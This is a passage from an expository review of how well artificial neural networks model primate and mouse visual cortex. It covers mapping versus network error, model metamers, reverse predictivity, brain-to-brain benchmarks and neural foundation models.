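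The best weight on roundness is 0.9 for the photographs and −0.9 for the cartoons, with an error of 0.19 in each case. Using the photograph weight on the cartoons gives an error of 3.43. The table's method counts the whole increase of 3.24 as mapping error and none as network error. Yet a network with a proper face feature would have predicted both sets perfectly with a single weight. The refit succeeded because roundness was also a shortcut in the cartoons, but with the opposite sign.

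Fitting one set of weights to both kinds of image together would reveal the problem. With equal numbers of photographs and cartoons, the best joint weight on roundness is 0, and the error rises to 1, the full variance of the site's responses. If the joint weights instead did nearly as well on each kind of image as weights fitted to that kind alone, the same features would work for both, and the original error would have been in the mapping. Ren and Bashivan fitted their two kinds of image separately, so their result does not distinguish an error in the network from an error in the mapping. A joint fit may also fail when the network has every relevant feature, because a site that pools cells with opposite preferences, or responds nonlinearly for some other reason, may need different weights for different images.

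Refitting on too few images also distorts the split, but in the other direction. If the researcher in the example had used fewer images and reached a refit error of 50 instead of 40, ten points of mapping error would have been counted as network error.

### Putting a known network in place of the brain

Researchers can measure the mapping error with a simulation. They treat an artificial network as if it were the brain, record from some of its units, and fit an encoding model to those recordings in the usual way. If the encoding model's backbone is an identical copy of the simulated brain, it has the right features, so whatever the model gets wrong is mapping error. For the result to apply to a real experiment, the simulation needs the same number of sites and images and the same amount of noise as that experiment.

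Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used this approach to test whether regression can identify the right architecture. They took six networks: three convolutional ones, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches with fully connected layers. Each network in turn served as the simulated brain, and all six were candidate models of it. The candidate with the same architecture as the simulated brain was trained from different random weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the simulated brain and computed their responses, without noise, to the 3,200 images of rendered objects that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT. They then fitted ridge regressions to these responses from every layer of every candidate.

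The right network had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong network scored higher for several layers of VGG-11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. A researcher recording from some layers of ResNet-18 would have concluded that the "brain" was most like CORnet-S and wrongly inferred that it had recurrent connections. For other layers, the right network scored highest, but its lead was not significant.

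Object renderings and photographs also separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise did, even for early layers. Photographs collected from the web separated them at least as well as images from ImageNet, which all the networks were trained on. Brain-Score's recordings from V1 and V2 use texture and noise images, so its comparisons for those areas may be the least informative.

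Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. So part of what AlexNet leaves unexplained in a monkey's responses may be variation that this kind of regression would fail to capture even if the model had the right architecture. But the two AlexNets started from different random weights and may have learned partly different features. Thobani and colleagues showed that linear regression also predicts poorly between such copies because it cannot undo the activation function, which is a fault in the form of the mapping rather than a shortage of data.

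The conditions were more favorable than those of a real experiment. The test used 3,000 units per layer, but the researchers estimate that the usual number of recording sites would correspond to between 1 and 200, and real recordings are noisy.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise, though they simulated people's judgements and not neurons. Their starting point was a public dataset in which people saw three of 1,854 pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. They took 20 vision networks and fitted a linear transformation to each network's features so that it reproduced 4.5 million of these choices. In such a model, the probability that a person picks picture $a$ from the three pictures $a$, $b$ and $c$ depends on the similarities $S$ between them:

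$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The more similar $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be chosen as the odd one out. A higher $T$ makes the choices more random. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 1 to a lorry, the lorry is chosen 58 per cent of the time when $T$ is 1 and 79 per cent of the time when $T$ is 0.5. Avitan and Golan adjusted $T$ for each network until its simulated choices were as variable as those of people, who agreed with the majority of other people 67.8 per cent of the time.

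Each network then generated a set of artificial choices, and the researchers tested how well all 20 networks predicted them, fitting every transformation from scratch. They repeated this 30 times per network, for 600 simulations at each dataset size, and counted how often the network that had generated the choices predicted them best.

| Simulated choices used for fitting | How often the right network won |
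|---|---|
| A few thousand | Less than 20 per cent |
| 100,000 | Less than 50 per cent |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80 per cent |

Picking at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time. Reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. The success rate levelled off near 70 per cent when ten more networks were added.

The errors were systematic: one version of CLIP was repeatedly the best predictor of data generated by other networks, and four of the 20 networks ranked, on average, worse than second at predicting their own data. Avitan and Golan traced much of this error to the fitted transformation. The more it had to rearrange a network's features to match people, the more easily other networks could predict the resulting choices. Less flexible transformations let them identify the right network more often, but made all the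 networks worse at predicting people.

They warn that their figures do not carry over to neural recordings, where each image yields many continuous measurements instead of one choice. The simulation was also easier than a real comparison because the correct network was always among the candidates, whereas no existing network matches the brain exactly.

Both studies tested their models on images of the same kind as the fitting images, so neither measured how much accuracy a correct network would lose on a different kind. A researcher could easily extend the method to measure this. They would fit a network to a real site, treat the fitted weights as the truth, and simulate the site's noisy responses to the same photographs. They would then refit the model to the simulated responses and test it on the new kind of image. If the real model's score fell by 0.4 and the simulated model's by 0.3,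 three quarters of the loss would occur even with a perfect network. If the simulated model's score fell by only 0.05, mapping error would be a poor explanation for the loss. This method would probably underestimate mapping error, because ridge regression has already shrunk the weights along directions in which photographs vary little, making the simulated site easier to learn than the real one. Using individual network units as the simulated sites, as Han and colleagues did, would be a useful check.

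### Using another animal as the model

Recordings from a second monkey can take the place of the network. The researcher uses photographs to fit a regression from the second monkey's IT sites to the first's, then tests it on the new images. Two monkeys' brains should have much the same features, so the drop in accuracy suggests roughly how much a good model would lose with the same photographs and regression. If the second monkey's sites still predict well where the networks fail, the networks probably lack something. If their accuracy drops as much as the networks' does, the drop is only weak evidence against the networks.

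A second animal is not a perfect model, even in principle. Thobani and colleagues point out that two individuals may treat different sets of images as equivalent, in which case no mapping between them can be exact. Recordings from an animal are also noisy, whereas a network's features are not. Suppose a site in one monkey carries exactly the same signal as a site in another, and its recording has a reliability of 0.75. Its measured responses will correlate with the other site's true responses at only 0.87. If new images evoke weaker responses and the reliability drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though the two sites still carry the same signal. The researcher therefore has to correct for noise in the predicting animal as well as in the predicted one, separately for each kind of image. A few hundred recorded sites may also miss features that the animal does have.

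Thobani and colleagues fitted and tested their mappings between animals on the same kinds of stimuli, so their results do not show how much worse the mappings would predict responses to unfamiliar kinds. Gifford and colleagues' data could show this, since the same eight people saw all the artificial images and the regression could be fitted on photographs that several of them had seen. Gifford and colleagues have already found that the artificial images evoke similar patterns in different people, more so in early visual areas than in later ones. But they used representational similarity analysis, which cannot show how well weights learned on photographs would transfer to the artificial images.

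### Images that no mapping could tell apart

Unlike all these designs, model metamers test the network without a regression. They are pairs of images that differ in their pixels but produce the same activations at some layer of a network. Any encoding model built on that layer must predict the same response to both images, even if its mapping is nonlinear and arbitrarily large, because it receives the same input. If a recorded site responds differently to the two images, the layer has lost information that the site uses, and no change to the mapping can recover it.

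Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise metamers made for many networks. To make each one, they ran a photograph through a network and stored the activations at one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until the activations at that layer matched the stored ones. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph. People then saw each image briefly and assigned it to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

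In the first experiment, 22 people judged metamers from five standard networks, three of which ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well models predict neural responses. Metamers from early layers looked like the original photographs. People's recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing for the last layers, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Results were similar when another 21 people judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets.

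Feather and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of late metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still near guessing |
| Training on images with altered textures, to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but well short of natural images |
| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable improvement |
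| Favouring smooth images during the search | Some improvement, less than from adversarial training |

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). This fits the V4 results, where adversarial training helped but the degree of robustness did not predict the synthetic score.

They also compared metamers with regression scores, taking for each brain area the network layer that predicted it best. Across 26 networks, the recognisability of the metamers correlated only modestly with the neural score for V4 and IT, and not significantly after correction for the number of tests. A layer can therefore score well even if people do not recognise its metamers. This is to be expected if the regression is tested only on photographs, since a layer can discard the difference between a dog and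 a particular patch of noise and still predict responses to dogs and chairs just as well.

The experiment shows a mismatch with human perception, but not necessarily with a recorded site. People's failure to recognise a metamer means that some stage of human vision distinguishes it from the photograph, but a given site in IT may not. Recording from IT while showing metamers to monkeys would test this. The network's responses to the metamer and the photograph also match only approximately, with correlations close to 1, and large regression weights could turn the small remaining difference into a real difference in prediction. A researcher should compute both predictions before claiming that they are the same.

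The test has a second gap, because it detects only information that people use and the network ignores. A network that responds to changes people cannot see has the opposite fault and can still pass. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass perfectly, and that a model that fails may still describe something in the brain, though not enough to account for recognition.

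Another possible objection is that each person might also treat some odd set of images as equivalent, and so fail the test against other people. Feather and colleagues could not rule this out, since making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses. They argue that quirks of this kind are not inevitable, because some changes to a network reduce them considerably. A later method, *MAME*, uses feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers, and may allow more direct study of people's own equivalences.

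Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers too, and across 219 network layers the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by matching several networks at once, switching from one to the next every ten steps. The late metamers became recognisable with four convolutional networks but not with four transformers. Adversarially trained transformers gave images that looked natural but were hard to recognise. They judged the images by other networks' classifications and by automatic measures of image quality, so the results still need confirming with people.

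Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, matched the responses that encoding models predict for human V1 and V4 rather than the network's activations, so their metamers depend on the regression as well as the network. They built 1,280 encoding models from 80 networks in 15 families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, using fMRI data from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They then made 9,000 metamers, each keeping the predictions of all the models in one family nearly unchanged. A metamer changed the predictions of its own family by 0.087 and those of other families by 0.413, on a scale where 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs.

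A metamer's own family inevitably has some advantage because of how Ono and colleagues made the images. In a more informative test, they judged the same metamers with encoding models fitted to a different person, which changed the weights but not the networks. The pattern of which families kept their predictions hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.872. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than from the weights fitted to one person's data. However, they fitted every model with the same rule, a ridge regression on 256 principal components, so any bias from that rule would also persist across people. They also compared the models only with one another, so the metamers on which the families disagree would make good stimuli for a brain scan, since at most one of two conflicting predictions can be right.

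## What does a high score show when many different models reach it?

Encoding models built on very different networks often score almost the same at predicting brain responses to ordinary pictures and films. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks on fMRI recordings of ten people watching about 1,100 three-second video clips. The best networks included V-JEPA 2 (which learns from unlabelled video by filling in hidden parts), two versions of CLIP, and a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. In most brain regions, several networks effectively tied for the highest score. Höfling and colleagues note that a 2024 survey by Conwell and others found that networks with vastly different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of a network's training images had the most consistent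 influence on the score.

Höfling and colleagues used a generous rule for calling a tie. They repeatedly resampled the ten people, found the range that held the leading network's average score in 95 per cent of the resamples, and counted any network whose average fell inside that range as tied. The range can be wide because some people's brain responses are more predictable than others'. If scores ran from 0.1 to 0.3 across people and the leader beat a rival by 0.01 in every one of them, the rival would still count as tied. The top networks' scores are close, but some of the differences between them may be real.

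### From the same predictions to the same computation

Suppose one calculator multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up answers in a stored table. They agree on every product in the table, so comparing those answers cannot show whether they work the same way. To find the difference, someone would have to time them, open them up, or ask for a product that isn't in the table.

A high neural score does not prove that a network computes as the visual cortex does. A network that does should predict the cortex's responses, but networks that compute differently may predict them too. In 2023, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticised the inference from successful prediction to shared computation. It is safer to infer a difference from a failed prediction, because a network that cannot predict the responses probably computes them differently, provided that the mapping is not at fault.

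A high score is stronger evidence that a network works like the brain when fewer networks that work differently also reach it. Suppose 90 per cent of brain-like networks would reach the score. If only 10 per cent of other networks would, reaching it multiplies the odds that a network is brain-like by nine. If 80 per cent of other networks would, the odds rise by only an eighth. When dissimilar networks get the same high score, either most of them reach it without working as the brain does, or their differences matter little and they share whatever the brain also uses.

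The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the present situation with astronomy's thousand years of epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to predict the positions of planets. It also describes a modern equivalent, a transformer that learned to predict planets' movements from simulated orbits without learning the laws that govern them. Neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

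A laboratory can use an accurate digital twin to choose which images to show an animal, and the model's inner workings do not matter as long as its predictions hold for those images. Höfling and colleagues therefore argue that the usual scores may be enough for a model used as a tool, but that claiming it computes as the brain does requires stronger evidence.

Thobani and colleagues also argue that researchers need not choose between the two goals. They base this on their inter-animal transform class, whose mappings predict the same brain area accurately from one animal to another and still tell different areas apart. Using such mappings, they found further support for topographic networks, which arrange their units on a simulated sheet so that neighbours tend to respond alike, as neurons in cortex do. A demanding comparison therefore need not reduce accuracy, but an accurate model can still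 have the wrong mechanism.

According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, a prediction that stays correct when conditions change may be necessary for a causal account, but finding the mechanism also requires measuring and manipulating the system's component processes. Accuracy on unfamiliar images is therefore better evidence than accuracy on a random split, because fewer wrong models would pass the test, but it does not identify the mechanism.

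### How alike are two animals?

A score is easier to interpret when there is a standard for how high it should be. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using another animal as that standard. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The proposed test also requires the model's internal responses to differ from a brain's no more than one individual's brain differs from another's.

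To apply it, a researcher picks a measure $\mathcal{M}$ of the difference between two sets of responses to the same stimuli, and calculates it for every pair of animals and for the model paired with each animal:

$$\Delta_{\text{animals}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ holds the responses of animal $i$ and $X_m$ those of the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the model-to-animal distances and the distances between animals, and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Feather and colleagues do not specify a distance measure, but they recommend the strictest suitable one and cite the inter-animal transform class for this. A model can therefore pass under one measure and fail under another.

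Existing models can look better when compared with a second brain than with a perfect score. If a network's noise-corrected score for a site is 0.54 and another monkey's recorded sites score 0.60, the network leaves nearly half the explainable variance unexplained but reaches 90 per cent of what a second brain achieves through the same kind of mapping. Feather and colleagues estimate that models are at about this level on common benchmarks for macaque IT, human fMRI with natural images, and mouse visual cortex. In monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, their example from outside the visual areas, the best models score far below other animals. They conclude that researchers should look for new benchmarks instead of chasing small gains on the saturated ones.

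The animal standard is also relevant to Malhotra and Bowers's 2024 complaint that networks predict IT largely from picture backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons themselves carry information about more than an object's category. Without a monkey-to-monkey comparison, nobody can tell whether a network's use of backgrounds is a flaw in the network or a property it shares with IT.

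The test is weak when there are few animals. With two monkeys, there are only two animal-to-animal scores, one for each direction of prediction, and two scores for the model. Even if the model's scores are the two lowest, a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of one third, so it can never reject a model, and the conclusion rests entirely on comparing averages. With three monkeys, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.024, and that calculation treats overlapping pairs of animals as independent.

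The brain-to-brain standard can also be too low. When Höfling and colleagues used linear regression on the video data, the best networks matched or beat the brain-to-brain scores in almost every region. Noise in the other person's recordings probably lowers those scores, since a network is unlikely to resemble a person's brain more closely than another human brain does. The networks did not match the brain-to-brain scores to the same extent under representational similarity analysis, so whether they met the standard depended on the measure.

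#### Comparing a region's relations to other regions

To distinguish networks with tied scores, Höfling and colleagues looked at how well each brain region predicts, or resembles, all the others. They call this the region's alignment pattern. A network layer that matches V4 should have the same pattern as V4 in another person's brain.

Suppose that one person's V4 scores 0.3 against another person's V1, 0.6 against that person's V4 and 0.4 against a face area. A network layer that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.35 on the same three comparisons has almost exactly the same pattern. A layer that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 matches V4 just as well, but its pattern correlates with the brain's at only 0.19 because it resembles V1 far too closely.

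The patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks that had tied on individual regions now differed sharply. Höfling and colleagues focused on representational similarity analysis for this comparison, so it is also vulnerable to properties that vary together in the stimuli. A pattern is harder to match by accident than a single score because a network has to get several relations right at once.

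### Predicting the network from the brain

Most comparisons measure forward predictivity, which is how well a network predicts the brain. Researchers can also run the same regression in the other direction, predicting each unit of a network layer from the responses of the recorded sites. Reverse predictivity is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over the units.

The two directions can give very different results. Suppose every recorded site responds to outline alone, and a network layer has one unit for outline and one for grain. The network predicts every site perfectly. The sites predict the outline unit perfectly and the grain unit not at all, so reverse predictivity is 50 per cent. If the layer gains eight more units unrelated to outline, the forward score can stay at 100 per cent, but the reverse score drops to 10. Forward predictivity does not penalise a network for containing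 features that the brain lacks.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar developed the measure and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. York University's announcement of the study, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), describes 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs, against various backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings, schematic forms and artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), reports responses to the 1,320 pictures, recorded at 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

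The networks predicted IT much better than IT predicted the networks. The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT responses could not predict. The asymmetry appeared across several architectures, including AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Predictions from one monkey to the other were about equally good in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry comes from a real mismatch between the networks and IT, not from the method.

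The monkeys are a good control for noise and the form of the regression, but not for the number of predictors. Two samples of IT sites are incomplete in similar ways, so they would predict each other about equally well even if both missed much of what IT represents. A network layer is fully observed and may have thousands of units, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of predictors in both directions. Some unpredicted units may also resemble neurons in V4 or elsewhere, since a layer need not correspond to one brain area.

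#### Shared units and behaviour

Muzellec and Kar next asked whether the units that IT can predict also predict behaviour better. Eighty people and the two macaques told the ten objects apart in pairs, 45 pairs in all. In the conference abstract, the tenth of network units that best matched IT predicted both species' performance better than the worst-matching tenth did (p < 0.05). The IT sites in one monkey that the other monkey's sites predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour.

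A shortage of recorded sites alone does not easily explain this result, because it would lower the reverse scores without obviously making the poorly predicted units less relevant to recognition. But the test may partly create the link between how predictable a unit is and how useful it is. The pictures varied in which object they showed, so a unit that strongly signals the object is both easier to predict from IT and more useful for telling objects apart. The shared units could simply be those with the most object information. Repeating the comparison on a task such as judging an object's position or size would show whether their advantage extends beyond naming objects.

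In the university's announcement, Kar argues that models whose features cannot be predicted from brain activity are not good hypotheses about the brain. But Muzellec, in the abstract for a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, still calls networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses of brain function and proposes using the measure to improve them. The low reverse scores count against the claim that a whole layer resembles IT, but leave open that part of it does. Muzellec also reports that larger networks and training on a single task raised the forward score but lowered the reverse one, as the outline and grain example would suggest if the added capacity goes into features that IT lacks.

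#### Can training remove the asymmetry?

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same asymmetry in a widely used set of recordings from 168 IT sites. To reduce it, they trained a ResNet-50 without labels and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance of its activations fell from one principal component to the next. Reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 per cent with the strongest penalty and the steepest fall.

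They describe the cost to forward predictivity as modest, but their combined score suggests otherwise. It is the harmonic mean of the two directions,

$$\text{BPI} = \frac{2 R_{\text{fwd}} R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}}$$

and it rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. With reverse scores of 12 and 29 per cent, the formula implies that the forward score fell from roughly 60 per cent to roughly 33. The network's activity also became concentrated in fewer dimensions, so there was less for IT to predict. A layer that kept only the outline unit would have perfect reverse predictivity in the earlier example, but would have lost its grain feature altogether. Reverse predictivity alone can therefore reward a network for discarding information, so researchers need to read it alongside the forward score.

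### Responses while the animal works

The recordings may make the networks look more brain-like than they are. Most benchmarks use animals or people who look passively at pictures, whereas everyday vision usually serves a purpose. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques the same 1,320 images twice, once during passive viewing and once while the monkeys had to tell objects apart. They recorded from 155 reliable IT sites in one monkey and 109 in the other.

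The 38 networks tested had learned to recognise objects, so they were expected to predict neural responses better during the active task. Instead, they predicted the passive responses modestly but consistently better. The drop from passive to active was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. By the later period, signals have had time to travel back and forth between neurons, which most of these networks cannot imitate. The abstract describes reverse predictivity as higher in passive viewing too, but its test of that difference is far from significant (p = 0.577). The statistics also treat the networks as the sample, so they show that the forward result holds across networks but don't show whether it would hold in other monkeys.

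IT responses during active viewing predicted which images the animals would find easy or hard better than responses during passive viewing did. When Fide and colleagues learned how IT responses change from passive to active viewing and applied the same change to the networks' activations, the networks also predicted behaviour better. They still consider passive recordings a sound basis for benchmarks, because the discrepancies were modest. But a network close to saturation on passive data may lack something that IT does when the animal needs to act on what it sees.

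Videos reveal another gap between models and the brain that a single average response per image would hide. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared human perception and macaque IT with networks for images and video. Human perception and IT were robust when the objects' appearance was disrupted but their motion stayed structured, while most video-recognition networks were not. Networks trained to predict what happens next in a video matched IT best, but none reproduced IT's shift from early responses dominated by appearance to later responses that represent motion regardless of appearance.

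### Equal scores from different representations

A tie in accuracy can also conceal differences within a single set of recordings. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, asked which parts of a brain region's response each network predicts. They used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at 515 photographs, in areas from V1 to V4. For each region, they predicted the responses in one half of the repeated trials from the other half and identified the patterns across voxels that these predictions reliably recovered. They then measured how much of each pattern was present in the predictions from a network:

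$$\text{coverage} = \left\| Q^\top u \right\|^2$$

Here $u$ is a reliable pattern, scaled to length 1, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the predicted responses. Suppose a region has two voxels and the reliable pattern is a change in the first voxel alone, so $u$ is (1, 0). If a network's predictions vary only along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the coverage is 0.8², or 0.64.

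The researchers compared four architectures, each with trained and with random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions predicted a region almost equally well, with correlations no more than 0.01 apart. In 23 of these cases, their average coverage differed by more than 0.035, while only one in ten similarly matched pairs of human brains differed by more than that. The trained version had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23. An untrained network that predicts early visual areas as well as a trained one therefore may not be an equally good model of them.

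Coverage shows that a pattern is present in a network's predictions, but not how accurately the network predicts it for each image. Nakamura and colleagues also caution that high coverage would not mean the whole network is brain-like, only the part that the regression uses, and only for the region and images tested.

#### Tied digital twins

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, found differences between digital twins trained on the same data with the same goal. They trained eight models on V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The models differed only in the part that processes each video frame. The researchers then froze the models' weights and tested what a linear classifier could read from their internal activity.

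Two of the models predicted neural responses with nearly the same accuracy, at correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. A classifier could detect a faint striped patch about equally well from either model's activity. But it could identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had 78 per cent of the time from the first model's activity, and only 61 per cent of the time from the second's. A researcher using these models to study how V1 represents orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used.

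Across all eight models, however, the more accurate ones generally gave better classification of orientation (correlation 0.79) and contrast (0.88). They also came closer to the population geometry of real mouse V1, which Lima and colleagues measured by how the variance of the activity falls across its principal components. If the variance of component $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the tenth component a tenth of the first one's variance, and an $\alpha$ of 2 gives it a hundredth. Experiments in mouse V1 have found values near 1. All the models had a higher $\alpha$, but it fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.81).

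That correlation comes from eight models of one family. A model can also predict individual neurons well and still get the geometry of the whole population's responses wrong. Lima and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in mouse digital twins, where correcting the geometry made the predictions less accurate.

#### Similar geometry, different division of labour

Measures that compare populations without a regression can miss differences too. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They gave some networks an extra objective that made each unit respond mainly to one digit, while units in the others responded to several digits in graded ways. They then compared both groups with the ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each.

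| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | about 98.5% | about 98.5% |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Centred kernel alignment, a related measure | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how responses are divided among units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The standard measures did not detect the researchers' deliberate change to how the networks divided computation among their units. The networks also behaved slightly differently when the digits were blurred. The effect is small and the networks are tiny, but the comparison shows that the extra objective caused the difference, whereas most comparisons between existing networks don't identify a cause.

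Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons recorded in mouse retina and cortex could reproduce the full population's scores on these measures almost perfectly. A high score may therefore depend on a small part of a population, and the rest could be doing something else. They argue that the scores describe what can be read from a population, not how its neurons are organised, but they do not claim that the scores are invalid.

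Individual neurons would be unimportant if only the geometry of the population mattered. Replacing the outline and grain units, with values $o$ and $g$, with two units that carry $(o+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(o-g)/\sqrt{2}$ only rotates the axes, so the distances between images and the predictions of a ridge regression stay the same. But neither new unit responds to outline alone. If the axes in brains and networks were arbitrary, two systems with the same geometry would usually have different axes.

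Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that representational axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They report that such axes have advantages such as fewer active neurons and shorter wiring to the next stage. Their measures of axis alignment also distinguished brain models that had nearly the same standard scores. Rotating a network's axes would therefore make it a worse model of the neurons, even though its ridge regression score would stay exactly the same.

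### What the networks have in common

A more favourable explanation for the ties is that different networks may learn some of the same features, and the brain may use these features too. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

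If the score depends mainly on this common core, networks with little else in common should get similar scores. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what the core contains. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 networks and reduced each network's similarities between pictures to 50 dimensions. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks, then asked people what the 64 pictures with the highest values on a dimension had in common.

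People could see no common property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food. Architecture, training goal, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which networks had more of these dimensions, and untrained networks had almost none. Networks with more of them also better predicted responses in macaque IT and human similarity judgements.

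These results support the view that the networks and the brain have something real in common. They also fit Conwell and colleagues' finding that captions alone predict much of IT, because captions preserve a core organised around kinds of object. But a feature that recurs across networks need not be the one the brain uses. If most of the networks learned from photographs in which cows stand on grass, a dimension that responds to grass could recur in all of them and predict any brain's response to cows in similar photographs.

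The small number of shared dimensions may also be partly a result of how similarity is measured. Representational similarity depends most on dimensions along which the responses vary a lot, so removing many low-variance dimensions changes it little. A site could still depend on one of those dimensions, as work on low-variance cortical activity suggests.

The core also does not account for most of what each network does. Mahner and colleagues found that a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to a network's overall similarity structure. A ridge regression can draw on both shared dimensions and those peculiar to one network, so two networks could score equally because they share a core and still make different errors on new images. If so, a mapping fitted only to the universal dimensions should lose less accuracy on new images than one fitted to the whole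 layer, and the predictions from different networks should stay closer together.

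## What makes the predictions transfer better?

Fixing errors in the network may not correct errors in the mapping or fill gaps in the stimuli. The most successful attempt so far, a digital twin of mouse visual cortex, changed all three at once.

### Training on large neural recordings

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from mice instead of labelled photographs. They call it a foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to new cases with little extra data. Eight mice watched more than 900 minutes of natural video in total while the team recorded about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas.

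The network has four parts. The first uses the mouse's pupil position to calculate which part of the screen reaches which part of the eye. The second adjusts for running speed and pupil size, which correlate with changes in visual cortex activity. The third and largest part, the core, computes 512 kinds of feature from the video. The fourth, the readout, gives each neuron one location and one set of feature weights, as in Ding and colleagues' digital twin.

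The researchers then froze the core and fitted the other three parts to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of natural video from each. As a control, they trained the whole model from scratch on each new mouse. They tested both versions on new videos and on five kinds of stimulus that neither version had been trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots.

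Each neuron's score was the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses, divided by the noise ceiling. With the shared core, the median score on new videos passed 0.65 in every mouse after less than 30 minutes of fitting data, while models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes. On the striped patches, the shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes, and models trained from scratch took more than an hour to match it. The shared core also predicted responses to the other kinds of stimulus better.

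These figures suggest a smaller loss than in most of the monkey and human tests. Squaring 0.55 and 0.65 gives about 0.30 and 0.42, a ratio of roughly 0.7, compared with ratios of 0.2 to 0.66 in MacaqueITBench. The comparison is rough because 0.55 and 0.65 are thresholds that the models passed with different amounts of data, not final scores.

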